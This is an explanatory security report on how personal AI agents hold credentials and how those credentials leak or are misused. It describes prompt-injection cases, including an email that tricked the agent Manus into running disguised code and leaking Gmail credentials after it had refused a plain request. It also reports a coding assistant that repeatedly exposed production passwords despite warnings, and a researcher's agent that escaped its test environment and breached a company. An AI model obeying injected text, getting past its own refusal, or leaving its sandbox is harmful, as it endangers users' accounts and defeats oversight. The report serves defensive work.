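# Key Management and Impersonation Risk for Personal AI Agents

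## What a personal agent holds and how it acts for its user

A personal AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out tasks for one person through that person's own accounts. It answers mail, moves appointments, fills in forms, writes code and pays for things, often while its user is away from the screen. Security engineers call the person it acts for the principal, who in the simple case is the user. A credential is anything a service accepts as proof of the right to act, such as a password or a long random string that a program sends with each request. A mail provider cannot see who is connecting, so it checks the credential and lets whoever presents a valid one do anything that credential allows.

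*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authentication, which establishes who is making a request, from authorization, which decides whether that party may take a particular action. An agent can hold a valid token and still lack the user's authority for the action it is about to take, and a service that checks only the token will not detect this.

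### The agents of late 2026

OpenClaw, an open-source agent that first appeared less than a year before October 2026, runs on the user's own computer. According to The Hacker News' *Bring Your Own Agent* (2026), it can access whatever that computer can. On an ordinary laptop, that means documents, websites where the user is already signed in, and any keys stored on the disk, including OpenClaw's own. Users extend it with add-ons called skills. Auth0, which sells a token storage service, objects that these skills share the agent's access when most of them need only a small part of it.

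Meta's Muse and OpenAI's dots run on their makers' servers instead. Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026. *Meta patched Muse's zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026) reports 2.5 million downloads in its first 13 days. *Meta launches Muse AI assistant* (Albergotti, 2026) likens it to a computer on Meta's servers that can control the user's email, calendar or health information on command. The comparison is nearly literal, since each user gets a dedicated virtual machine, a simulated computer walled off from everyone else's, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). The machine has its own browser and stores the credentials for every service the user connects. Users give Muse orders in its app or in WhatsApp.

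OpenAI introduced dots to Pro subscribers on September 29, 2026, and to Plus subscribers on December 2. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that each dot has its own computer. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. To do this, the dot probably needs the receipt from the user's mailbox and the user's login at the shop.

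Local and hosted agents are already becoming harder to tell apart. The Hacker News reports that on September 18 Meta released a Mac version of Muse that can, with the user's permission, open local files and notes as well as mail and calendars, or access the whole disk. A dot can also work from the user's laptop once the user connects it.

SiliconANGLE lists email, calendar, financial, health and fitness, and smart-home apps among those Muse needs. ChatGPT's connections can read from and write to Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive, SharePoint and Dropbox, according to OpenAI's *Manage Connected Applications in ChatGPT* (2026). Google's assistant Gemini can draw on Gmail, Calendar, Drive and Photos, and Google's *About personalization with Connected Apps* adds Google Wallet, including payment methods and information on linked financial accounts. Linking more accounts makes an agent more useful but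 also exposes more of the user's data. The Korea Daily's *AI Personal Agents* (2026) attributes enthusiastic reviews that Muse "found hidden money in the bank" to this kind of linking. Hed Kovetz, a security expert interviewed in CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data*, would like the help but doesn't trust any of the commercial agents with email, banking details or health records.

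### Four kinds of credential

What an agent holds depends on how it signs in. If it signs in to a website with a password, the site returns a session cookie, a random string that the browser sends with every later page request so the site doesn't have to ask for the password again. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that dots have worked this way since December 2, when they gained the ability to sign in through ChatGPT's Password Manager or 1Password. OpenAI says that with 1Password the model never sees the password. But the user approves the login once, and Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) points out that the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. Until then, the cookie gives access to the account even if the model never saw the password.

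An application programming interface (API) is the part of a service that other programs use. An API key is a fixed secret string that identifies an account to the service. The user typically creates one on a settings page and pastes it into the agent. Agents rely on these keys for unofficial integrations, according to The Hacker News, and the keys tend to be long-lived.

The remaining two come from OAuth, the standard by which a user lets an application use an account without handing over the password. The user's permission is called a grant, and it lasts until it expires or someone revokes it. Under that grant, the application receives an access token, a short-lived string that it sends with each request. It often also receives a refresh token, which lasts longer and can be exchanged for new access tokens. Each access token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for the kinds of action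 it allows. Auth0 explains that a token for reading calendar events cannot send email, and that a Gmail token does not work at GitHub. Access token lifetimes vary by provider. Giant Swarm's *Agent Platform security and SSO*, the documentation of a company that runs agent infrastructure for businesses, gives a default of 30 minutes, after which the software fetches a new token in the background.

| Credential | Usual lifetime | What it permits | Who can cancel it |
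|---|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Until the session ends: hours on a bank's site, often weeks or months elsewhere | Nearly everything the user can do on the site, although some sites ask for the password again before sensitive changes | The site, or the user by signing out or ending all sessions in the account settings |
| API key | Usually until someone deletes it | Whatever the service attaches to the key, sometimes the whole account | The account holder, on the service's settings page, or the service |
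| Access token | Minutes to hours | The actions its scopes name, at one service | The provider, although many providers simply let it run out |
| Refresh token | Days to months, sometimes with no fixed end | Getting new access tokens within the same grant | The user, by removing the application at the provider; the provider; often the application itself |

Clearing cookies in the agent's browser deletes only the agent's copy, so anyone who has stolen the cookies can keep using them until the site ends the session.

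In their ordinary form, all four work for whoever holds them, which makes them worth stealing. A token that works this way is called a bearer token. The service requires no further proof, so a copy works as well as the original. The rightful holder still has the original, so no loss reveals the copying.

### How an agent gets access to a mailbox

Agents connect to consumer services such as email mainly through OAuth consent, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains sign-in standards. This usually takes the form of the authorization-code flow, which works as follows for an agent that reads mail.

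1. Before any user arrives, the agent's maker registers the agent with the mail provider. The maker receives a client ID, a public identifier for the application, and tells the provider the web address to which replies should go.
2. The user asks the agent to connect a mailbox. The agent generates a random string, keeps it, and sends the user's browser to the provider's sign-in page. The request includes the client ID, the return address, the scope the agent wants (here, reading mail) and a hash of the random string, a kind of fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly work back to the string.
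3. The user signs in on the provider's own page. In the user's own browser, this keeps the password away from the agent.
4. The provider shows which application is asking and what it wants to do, and the user approves or refuses. OpenAI's *Connecting and managing app accounts in ChatGPT* advises users to pick the account that holds the information they need and to review the requested permissions before approving.
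5. After approval, the provider sends the browser back to the return address with an authorization code, which works once and expires within minutes.
6. The agent sends this code straight to the provider, along with the random string from step 2. The provider hashes the string and compares the result with the hash it already has. Anyone who intercepted the code on its way through the browser lacks the string and gets nothing for it.
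7. The provider returns an access token and, if the agent asked to work while the user is away, a refresh token.
8. The agent sends the access token with each request for mail. The mail service checks that the token is still valid and that its scope covers reading, and returns the messages.
9. When the access token expires, the agent presents the refresh token and receives a new one. The user does nothing and normally sees nothing.

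The exchange with the random string is called Proof Key for Code Exchange (PKCE). South reports that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting AI agents to outside tools and data, requires it. The check in step 8 is just as important, because a scope limits an agent only if the service enforces it. OpenAI advises developers to enforce scopes on every call and reject expired tokens.

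The agent ends up with an access token that lasts perhaps an hour and a refresh token that lasts much longer. It has no password, and it cannot send mail because the user approved only reading. The provider records which user granted which scopes to which application, and the user can revoke the grant there without changing the password. This is a clear improvement on a saved login, which gives the agent full access to the account and gives the provider no sign that an application is involved.

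Agents also have their own permission settings, which users can easily mistake for the grant. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says its settings control when ChatGPT may read from an account or act in it, but do not change what the provider has granted. If a user grants full mail access and then tells ChatGPT to ask before sending, the setting restricts ChatGPT, but the token can still be used to send mail. Meta lets Muse's users choose between reading mail and also sending it, but its announcement does not make clear whether the choice narrows the token, which would also limit anyone who stole it, or only restricts Muse.

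The flow is also better at identifying the user than the agent. South separates the task of authenticating the agent software as a trusted client from that of authenticating the human and capturing what they meant to delegate. Step 3 handles the human, but the agent's identity depends on the registration in step 1, which may involve little checking. Some MCP services have let any program register itself automatically, which South criticises because it fills a service with anonymous clients. The consent screen may then show a name entered by a stranger.

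### Five cases of acting as someone else

"The agent did something I did not want" can describe several different events, and a remedy for one may be useless against another.

- The agent uses the user's own credential, so the service records the user: a dot signs in to a shop with a saved password, and the shop's log shows the customer.
- A thief acts as the user with a leaked credential: someone copies a session cookie from the agent's machine and opens the mailbox from another country.
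- An outsider poses as the user to the agent: someone who has taken over the user's messaging account tells the agent to buy gift cards.
- A thief poses as the agent: someone copies the key with which an agent proves its own identity and makes requests under the agent's name.
- Prompt injection turns the agent against its user: an email contains a sentence telling the agent to forward last month's invoices to a stranger, and the agent forwards them.

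An agent that signs in with its user's password is impersonating the user, in the sense that the service takes the agent for the user, even though the user has agreed to it and nobody is being attacked. To the service, according to The Hacker News, "it looks like the employee is logging in." South wants delegation instead, where the agent acts under its own name with the user's authority and the service can see both, for instance through a token that names the two of them. Impersonation is a problem partly because it weakens accountability. After a disputed purchase, the shop cannot tell from its log which actions were the customer's and which were the software's. Some services already refuse to accept agents that browse this way. Amazon blocks Muse, according to The Hacker News, because Muse does not identify itself as a bot while browsing.

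An agent that impersonates its user also makes a thief's logins harder to detect. If the agent routinely logs in to the user's mailbox from a data centre at four in the morning, a thief's login from a data centre at that hour looks normal. Thieves usually steal credentials from personal computers with infostealers, malware that copies saved passwords, cookies and key files and sends them to its operator. A computer running a local agent has more of these to copy.

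An attacker who can pose as the user to the agent doesn't need access to the user's mailbox, because the agent already has it. In September 2026 Patrick Wardle, founder of the Objective-See Foundation, disclosed a flaw in Muse's Mac app that exposed the token used to control the agent. In a demonstration described by Columbus, Wardle used a hijacked Muse session to get the location of a linked iPhone and start a Bluetooth scan on it. The attack was limited to malware already running under the user's account on the Mac, which can do plenty of harm by itself. But the malware needed no special permissions from macOS, and the attack reached a second device. Meta fixed the app within a day. The token was a credential for the agent itself, which a list of the user's mail, bank and shop logins would leave out.

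A thief can impersonate an agent only if the agent has its own identity with the service. An agent that logs in with the user's saved password has no such identity. Giving the agent its own credentials creates something new to protect, but a thief who steals them can do only what that agent could do, and the user's own login stays secure.

### The confused deputy

Prompt injection is text placed in material an agent reads, which the agent then follows as an instruction. It works because a language model receives both its user's orders and the contents of an email as text and cannot reliably tell them apart. In the invoice example, nobody has stolen anything. Every check in the OAuth flow passes because the mail provider receives a valid token with the right scope from the registered application, acting under a grant the user gave.

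Computer scientists named this problem long before language models. They call a program a confused deputy when someone tricks it into misusing its legitimate authority. The standard example is a compiler, a program that translates source code, which has permission to write to a billing file because it records charges there. A user with no permission to access the billing file names it as the compiler's output file, and the compiler overwrites the bills. The user was allowed to run the compiler and the compiler was allowed to write to the file, but the compiler wrongly used its own authority to carry out a request from someone who had no authority over that file.

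Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a variant of the same problem, in which untrusted content is treated as if it had the authority of the human at the top of the chain. They trace it to the double role of tools such as an inbox, which is a protected resource that the agent needs authority to read, but also a place where any stranger can leave text. They therefore propose that whenever an agent is about to act, the system should check both what authority the user delegated and where the content that prompted the action came from. A bearer token provides only part of the information needed for the first check and none for the second. They found few documented deployments in which every important action can be reliably traced to a person, stays within what that person delegated, and can be challenged afterwards.

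Vendors also use other kinds of checks. When Muse proposes an action, a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta also says that Muse can use stored credentials without seeing them. This makes it harder to persuade the agent to reveal a password, but it does little about the forwarded invoices, where the agent only needs to use its access. OpenAI says that its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce the risk but don't remove it, according to Xcelcor.

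An experiment with Manus, another commercial agent, shows how an injection can lead to credential theft. Researchers at the security firm Salt Security sent an email to a test Gmail account that they had linked to the agent. Manus refused a plain instruction to run the code in the message. When the researchers disguised the code and presented decoding it as part of reading the email, Manus ran it, and they obtained the account's Gmail and Google Drive credentials, The Korea Daily reports. An attacker with those credentials would no longer need Manus to get into the account. A single success on a test account does not show how often the attack would work.

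## Listing the agent's credentials and the ways they leak

A user can revoke only the credentials they know about, and an agent that has run for several months may hold some its user has forgotten. Anyone setting up an agent, or assessing one already in use, should therefore start by listing its credentials.

### Making the inventory

1. Open the agent's settings and note every connected application, saved login and pasted key. If the agent runs on the user's own computer, add its configuration files and the environment variables, the named settings that an operating system passes to programs and in which programmers often keep keys.
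2. Check the same connections from the other end. Most large services have a page that lists applications with access, API keys and open sessions, and it may include grants that the agent's own settings no longer display.
3. For each credential, write down the service, the account, the type, the scope, the date of issue and the expiry date. Take the scope from the service's page, because the agent's permission settings may be narrower than the token.
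4. Look for every copy. The usual places are configuration files, backups, logs, chat history, the agent's memory (notes it keeps between sessions) and the systems of any company that hosts part of the agent.
5. Record who can revoke the credential and on which page.
6. Add whatever controls the agent itself, such as the token that the flaw in Muse's Mac app exposed, or the messaging account from which the user gives orders.

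The list should identify each secret by a label or its last four characters, because a list of the full strings would be one more copy to protect. Searching for the secrets without the agent's help is also safer, since anything the agent reads can end up in its chat history.

Zeabur, a small hosting platform, is shutting down partly because its list of credentials was incomplete. *Your suppliers hold copies of your keys* (Heaton, 2026) reports that Zeabur replaced its credentials after a breach in August 2026 but missed its administrator tokens, which had no expiry date and had not changed since January 2024. On October 14 and 15, an attacker used leaked internal credentials to read about 3.2 million environment variables belonging to 321,810 accounts. The number of secrets was probably lower, because environment variables also hold ordinary settings. Customers with perfect records of their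 own computers could still have lost their keys, so suppliers belong in step 4. Heaton counts six suppliers that told customers of leaked secrets between October 14 and 21.

### Five credentials in order of reach

In a hypothetical case, a freelance programmer runs an agent on a laptop, gives it orders through a chat bot, and keeps a few of its background jobs on a rented hosting platform. The inventory lists five credentials. The table ranks them by reach and then by lifetime. Reach means everything a holder can get to, either directly or by getting into other accounts.

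| Rank | Credential | Scope | Expiry | Copies | Who can revoke it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mailbox refresh token | Read, send and delete all mail | None | Agent's credential file, nightly backup | The user or the mail provider |
| 2 | Code-host token | Read and change 40 repositories | 11 months away | Configuration file, hosting platform, an old chat transcript | The user or the code host |
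| 3 | Chat-bot token | Receive messages sent to the bot and reply as the bot | None | Configuration file, a log | The user or the messaging service |
| 4 | Calendar refresh token | Read and change events | 90 days away | Agent's credential file, nightly backup | The user or the calendar provider |
| 5 | Model-provider API key | Run AI models, up to $500 a month | None | Configuration file, hosting platform | The user or the model provider |

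A repository holds a project's code and its history. Someone who can read 40 repositories can search them for more credentials, and someone who can change them may be able to alter software that other people install. Both happened at LiteLLM, which makes software for routing requests to many AI models. The company's account, *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Wang, 2026), traces a compromised release to a master key that someone had committed to a public repository in May. That key led to the theft of three GitHub tokens, and on October 21 LiteLLM's own release system published the tampered version. An inventory entry for the master key would not, by itself, have shown what else an attacker could reach with it.

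The chat-bot token ranks third because a thief could read the programmer's orders and reply as the agent, perhaps to ask for a sign-in code. The token does not normally let its holder send messages as the user, so it would not be enough on its own to give the agent orders. A thief with the calendar token could learn where the programmer will be and write instructions into an event for the agent to read, though a stranger can often plant such instructions without the token by sending an invitation.

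The model key comes last because the monthly limit caps the loss, provided that the provider stops serving requests at $500 instead of just sending a warning. Since the key never expires, a thief who stayed within the limit could still spend $6,000 in a year. This order is based only on the damage a theft would do, not on how likely the theft is, and in late 2026 thieves were hunting model keys in particular.

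### From the mailbox to other accounts

Many websites let users reset a forgotten password by email. A thief who holds the mailbox token can search old messages for receipts and welcome emails, which reveal where the programmer has accounts. The thief then requests a password reset at one of those sites, opens the emailed link, chooses a new password and signs in. Because this token also permits deletion, the thief can delete the reset email and any notice that the password has changed.

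Some sites have no passwords and instead email a link or a code at every sign-in. The thief changes nothing on these sites, so the programmer can keep using the account without noticing that someone else is using it too. A token limited to reading mail would be enough for either method, although the messages would stay in the mailbox, where the user could find them.

Accounts that also require a code from an authenticator app or a physical security key are harder to take over through email, unless the site lets people replace those by email too. To see which accounts the mailbox exposes, the user can go through their important ones and mark each that can be recovered by email alone. The list will be long for most people, and it belongs in the inventory next to the mailbox token.

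Old mail can also contain credentials. *Introducing Agentic Secret Finder* (Chen, 2026), which describes a Microsoft detection tool, lists emails, chat logs, documents and screenshots as places where leaked credentials turn up and where tools that search for fixed patterns struggle. Anyone holding the token can read a password that a client emailed to the programmer three years ago, and can use it if it still works.

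### Secrets published in code

Programmers often write a key into a file while testing and then upload the file. GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding such secrets, scans public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, the largest code-hosting site. Its report *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) counts 28,649,024 new secrets in public commits during 2025, 34% more than in 2024 and up from about 11 million in 2021. GitGuardian explains that each figure covers only secrets newly found that year, so older secrets that remain online are not included.

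The count covers strings that GitGuardian's detectors identified as secrets. It leaves out private repositories and other sites, and it does not show how many of the secrets worked or whether anyone stole them. The rise does not necessarily mean that programmers became more careless, because the number of commits scanned apparently grew by 43%, in which case secrets per commit fell slightly.

According to daily.dev's (2026) summary of its report, GitGuardian found more than 1.27 million leaked credentials for AI services and 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, where users tell an agent how to connect to its tools. Secrets appeared in 3.2% of commits made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, compared with a baseline of 1.5%. This comparison doesn't show that the agent caused the difference, because people who code with an agent may be less experienced or may build more software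 that needs keys.

For *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (Truffle Security, 2026), Truffle Security, another maker of detection tools, scanned a snapshot of about 224 million public repositories, with data through August 7, 2025. On July 27 and 28, 2026, it tested each candidate credential with the service that had issued it, and 543,699 still worked. Half of those had been public for more than 784 days, and the oldest dated from 2009.

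This method supports a firmer conclusion because every credential in the total gave access to something when tested, but it misses many others. The snapshot excludes earlier commits, branches other than the main one, and anything uploaded after the cut-off date. The total also leaves out credentials that their owners revoked before the test. Dividing Truffle's total by GitGuardian's would therefore not give the share of leaked secrets that work.

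Both companies' figures suggest that owners rarely revoke leaked credentials. *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don't Know What Will Break* (The Hacker News, 2026) cites a GitGuardian finding that 64% of the valid secrets it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026. A likely reason is that owners don't know what will stop working if they replace a key. A good inventory helps because it records where each key is used.

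GitHub's push protection blocks an upload when it recognises a secret. Truffle Security estimates that this roughly halves the rate at which recognised types of credential reach public code, but 51.8% of the working credentials the company found were of types that push protection does not recognise. Pogorelec reports in *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push* (2026) that GitHub added an AI detector for passwords and other credentials in October 2026. The detector should narrow that gap for new uploads, but it does not protect secrets already online.

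Attackers now use agents to search the same places. Microsoft's *Threat actors use agentic AI tooling to find and abuse exposed secrets* (2026) describes intruders who used ARTEX, an agent framework for offensive security work, to search GitHub for OAuth application secrets. An application uses such a secret to prove its identity, so a thief can act with whatever access an organisation has given that application. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) reports that, from October 28, someone at a single internet address signed in to several organisations with leaked credentials that were still valid. In one case the intruders took more credentials and data from Microsoft's cloud storage and used its AI services. Microsoft can see this activity because it runs the services under attack, but its observations don't show how often similar searches succeed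 elsewhere.

Deleting a key from the latest version of a file does not hide it from such a search. The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Hacker Targets Perplexity, Reportedly Breaches Two Other Companies* (2026) describes an agent that searched commit history, published software packages and fragments that no longer belonged to any branch. The AI company Perplexity kept it out, but related attacks obtained cloud credentials at two other companies. If the programmer in the example finds a key in any public repository, past or present, the key needs replacing.

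The code-host token can leak in the same way. *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that GitGuardian found 474 working keys for GitHub Apps, which are programs that users or organisations authorise to act on their repositories. Some had administrator access.

### Secrets that agents print and save

An agent can expose a credential while doing ordinary work. When it runs a command, the output normally goes into the conversation so that the model can read it. If the command lists environment variables, any keys stored in them appear there too. The agent's software then sends that text to the model provider and may keep it in transcripts, logs and backups.

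In November 2026, NordLayer, which sells network security to businesses, described a coding assistant that leaked working passwords during a routine code review (Udinmwen, 2026, *'I leaked secrets'*). The assistant could not find its configuration file, so it read all of the computer's environment variables, which contained the passwords. Across ten sessions, it repeatedly read whole configuration files and exposed production passwords and tokens for a personnel system, despite warnings from earlier sessions. The case shows that an agent can leak credentials repeatedly without an attacker, but a single case from a security vendor does not show how common the behaviour is.

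A convenience setting can also leak a password. Claude Code asks before running certain commands, and users can choose not to be asked again about a command they have approved. The program stores that approval in a settings file, along with any password the command contained. Anyone who later uploads the whole project folder publishes the password with it.

The security company Apiiro searched public repositories for such files and found 2,539 distinct secrets, including database passwords and API keys, in 1,994 repositories (Smith, 2026, *The Convenience Click That Put 2,539 Secrets on Public GitHub*). InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) attributes 1,122 of them to the local settings file, and another 1,160 to commit history, a shared settings file and saved chat transcripts. Private repositories and ordinary laptops, which the search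 did not cover, may contain many more such files. Those files are harmless until someone else gets access to them.

Most text searches miss credentials that appear in images. Glow's *PixelLeak* reports that coding agents, asked to attach screenshots to proposed changes, had placed more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages. The leaks affected developers at over 300 organisations, and some images exposed secrets or access to live administrator accounts. The total includes all the internal images, most of which may contain no credentials.

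The inventory should therefore cover chat transcripts, approval files and screenshots. A credential that appears in any of them should count as leaked if the material has left the user's control. Replacing the credential is usually easier than finding out who has read it.

### Stolen model keys

Running a large AI model costs money, so a key that bills someone else is easy to sell. Security researchers call stealing and using such access LLMjacking. In *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), Read and McCarthy of the cloud security company Wiz count at least nine platforms that disclosed breaches in October 2026. The public reports describe attackers looking for stored environment variables, especially those that give access to AI models. The count depends on what companies chose to disclose, and it does not show that one group carried out all the attacks.

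Read and McCarthy followed two stolen business keys. Within 30 minutes of the theft, someone had tested each key with a single request to a model. For several days the thieves sent only 14 to 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. One key was then used for about 800,000 requests over 30 hours, until its owner dealt with it. A user watching for a sudden bill would have noticed nothing during the quiet days, when revoking the key would have prevented nearly all of the cost.

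On October 30, the hosting platform Northflank told customers on its status page to "[a]ssume all environment variables have been decrypted", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Northflank Tells Customers to Rotate All Secrets After Breach* (2026). Northflank added that users had reported unauthorised use of AI keys they had stored there. It had not disclosed how the attackers got in or how many customers they affected. Two days later, Trigger.dev, which runs background jobs for software developers, also reported a breach. In *Security Disclosure* (2026), its chief technology officer, Allam, confirmed that an attacker had reached the environment variables of some customer organisations. The notice does not mention any use of stolen AI keys, so it is evidence only that the variables were exposed.

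On November 4, *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) grouped WorkOS, which sells sign-in software to other companies, with Northflank and Trigger.dev. Two days later, WorkOS's *Update for October 30th, 2026 Data Security Incident* (2026) traced its intrusion to a security researcher's agent that had escaped its test environment while running ARTEX. The agent found an internal sales tool on the open internet and got in with a predictable credential that developers had meant only for testing. It copied customers' contact details and summaries of sales and support conversations. The researcher later confirmed deleting the data. The agent first got in on October 25, but WorkOS didn't notice until October 30, when an employee saw unusually heavy use of a connected system. No one stole a model key, but the incident is a reason to include test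 credentials in an inventory.

Cost estimates vary with the victim. Read and McCarthy cite social media posts by individual users billed hundreds to thousands of dollars. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) gives a maximum for organisations, not a typical loss. Bot Mutiny reports that in two cases Wiz investigated, about 2.5 million requests produced roughly $100,000 in charges, or four cents per request. At that price and the pace of the 30-hour burst, a thief would use up the programmer's $500 limit in about half an hour. If the provider enforces the limit, the loss stops there, but the agent also stops working until the programmer raises the limit or the next month begins.

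## Limiting what each credential allows

In 1975, MIT computer scientists Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, which is that a program should have only the permissions its job requires. It suits personal agents because it limits the damage even when nobody notices an attack. A thief with a stolen token and an agent following an injected instruction can both do only what the credential allows.

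The permissions a job requires are harder to specify when the agent chooses how to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, points out that different methods of reaching the same goal can need different permissions. An agent asked to prepare a report could process the records on the user's laptop or send them to an online service, but sending them requires permission to disclose them. A user who sets permissions in advance has to guess which method the agent will use, or choose one by withholding the permissions that other methods need.

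### Five choices

For each credential in the inventory, the user can decide what the agent may do, which items it may access, how long it may use the credential, how much it may spend, and whose account it may act in.

For email, the levels of action are usually reading, drafting and sending. If an agent can only draft, the user has to send each message and can check the recipient first. Agents are starting to send messages themselves. In August 2026, TechRadar's *I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply* reported that Anthropic's Claude could now send Gmail messages without asking for permission, as well as draft them, and that users were divided about it.

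A credential can cover everything in an account or only specific items. Some code hosts let the user choose which repositories a token covers, and Google Drive has a scope limited to files that the application created or that the user opened with it. Mail providers rarely offer anything similar, so a user can't normally limit access to correspondence with one client.

A time limit ends access when the work ends, so a token for a two-week project doesn't still work a year after it ends. A spending cap sets the largest possible loss in advance. Unlike the other limits, which apply to each action separately, it applies to the total of many actions.

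The agent can also have its own account, to which the user sends only what the agent needs. Hale (2026), in *Google reveals Gemini Agents*, reports that Google's new agents for work will get their own Gmail accounts. When a provider can't restrict access to particular items, a separate account is often the best substitute. An "Allow All" grant, like the one involved in the breach at the hosting company Vercel, includes none of these limits.

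### The programmer's credentials after narrowing

The freelance programmer's five credentials could shrink as follows, assuming that each service offers the setting.

| Credential | Before | After | What a thief loses | What a thief keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mailbox refresh token | Read, send and delete all mail | Read and draft in a separate mailbox that receives only clients' mail | The archive, password-reset emails, and sending or deleting as the programmer | Clients' recent messages |
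| Code-host token | Read and change 40 repositories for 11 more months | Read and change one repository for 30 days | 39 repositories and ten months | The one repository |
| Chat-bot token | Receive and answer all messages to the bot | The same, but the bot belongs to no group chats | Other people's conversations | The programmer's orders, and the ability to reply as the bot |
| Calendar refresh token | Read and change events | See only when the programmer is free or busy | Titles, places and guests, and the ability to plant instructions in events | The pattern of the programmer's week |
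| Model-provider API key | $500 a month | $50 a month, one model | Up to $450 a month | Up to $50 a month |

Narrowing a credential's permissions is sometimes not enough. If the agent lost only its permissions to send and delete mail, someone with its credential could still reset the programmer's passwords, because that requires only reading the reset emails. Moving the agent to a separate mailbox prevents this, provided that the forwarding rule lists the clients whose mail should go there. A rule that forwards everything except mail from known reset senders would still forward reset emails from any site the programmer had forgotten. The drawback of a separate mailbox is that the agent can no longer find old mail, such as a three-year-old receipt.

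Cutting the code token's access from 40 repositories to one stops a thief from using it to search the other 39 for keys or alter their software. How much this helps depends on which repository remains. If it contains a program that thousands of people install, most of the danger to others remains, and a single forgotten key in its history could give the thief access to everything else. The programmer can reduce both risks by searching that repository for secrets first and by having the code host require a person's approval before any change reaches the main version.

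A thief who used the model key at the pace of the 30-hour burst that Wiz recorded would reach the $50 monthly limit in roughly three minutes. A patient thief who stayed under the limit for a year would cost the programmer $600 instead of $6,000. But a low limit also makes it easier for a thief to stop the agent by using up the month's budget at once.

Limiting permissions does little to protect the chat-bot token. Some messaging services issue a single token that controls the whole bot, and the agent needs most of that control to receive instructions. The programmer can keep sign-in codes and other secrets out of the chat, but the token's security depends mainly on how it is stored.

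Creating a narrower token does not disable the old one. The programmer's inventory lists a copy of the code token in an old chat transcript, and that copy will give access to all 40 repositories until the programmer revokes the token.

### Where ordinary scopes run out

The provider decides which scopes exist, and users can't edit them. For example, Gmail's scope for managing drafts also permits sending, so a user who wants an agent to draft but never send has to rely on the agent's own settings.

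The scope that permits sending email also doesn't specify a recipient or a purpose. Suppose the programmer's agent sends invoices to an accountant every month, and an injected instruction tells it to forward them to a stranger. The scope covers both actions, so the mail provider allows both. Zhou and Zhang describe the scopes in MCP's authorization rules, and in a similar standard for communication between agents, as coarse-grained too.

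Providers have some reason to keep scopes few and broad. Each extra scope needs an explanation on the consent screen, and people shown 50 of them would probably approve them all. More scopes also would not cover facts known only when the agent acts, such as the address on a particular email.

Surapani and colleagues argue that a system should authorize each action when the agent attempts it, instead of relying on one broad credential issued at the start. This doesn't prevent harm that accumulates across many individually authorized actions, which they count among the main unsolved gaps. Reading any single message may be harmless, but an agent that reads 20,000 in a row has effectively copied the mailbox.

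Bounded Agents, a system in Zhou and Zhang's survey, keeps a session history and a budget and refuses prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes it decides on requests one at a time. Otherwise, two requests arriving together could each fit within the remaining budget but jointly exceed it.

### Rich Authorization Requests

An extension to OAuth lets an application ask for something more exact than a label. Torsten Lodderstedt, Justin Richer and Brian Campbell published it in 2023 as *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, also known as RFC 9396. The application describes the access it wants in a structured list called `authorization_details`. A request to send one email to the accountant might look like this:

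```json
[
  {
    "type": "mail_send",
    "actions": ["send"],
    "identifier": "sam@freelance.example",
    "recipients": ["books@accountant.example"],
    "max_messages": 1
  }
]
```

Only `type` is required. It identifies the kind of permission and determines which other fields the provider should expect. The standard defines `actions` and `identifier` for general use, and in this example `identifier` is the mailbox. A mail provider would have to define the type itself, along with `recipients` and `max_messages`.

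The agent sends this list instead of a scope in step 2 of the authorization-code flow described earlier. The consent screen can then show the accountant as the recipient, and the provider ties the approved details to the token. When the agent tries to send a message, the mail service checks the recipient's address against the list and refuses to send if it doesn't match. A thief who copied the token could send only one email, to the accountant. An injected instruction to forward the invoices to a stranger would fail even if the agent tried to follow it.

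The provider still cannot enforce the token's purpose. It can compare an address with a list, but no mail server can reliably judge whether a message serves bookkeeping, so a field reading "for bookkeeping" would only inform the person at the consent screen. An attacker could still use this token to send the accountant false bank details.

The extension also needs support from both sides. It fits payments well because the amount and the payee are most of what a bank has to check. One of the standard's examples is a transfer of €123.50 to a named merchant. Mail and calendar services have no common set of types, and a user can't add the feature to a service that lacks it. Approving a new request for every email would be tiresome, so a practical version would probably allow a short list of regular recipients for a month or so.

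### Permissions chosen for the task

Software can select permissions when a task arrives, so the user doesn't have to predict what the agent will need. An agent told to move Thursday's call would get a token that lets it change calendar events but gives it no access to mail. Zhou and Zhang describe several ways to do this. El Helou and colleagues' method compares the meaning of the task with the meanings of the available scopes and issues a token for the scopes that match. MiniScope selects permissions that cover the agent's proposed plan.

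Either method can go wrong when the scopes are chosen. If a language model picks the scopes, it may misread the task and grant too much access. If it picks them after reading an email from a stranger, the stranger can influence the choice. Conseca, another system in the survey, avoids the second problem by deriving its rules only from context that someone has designated as trusted.

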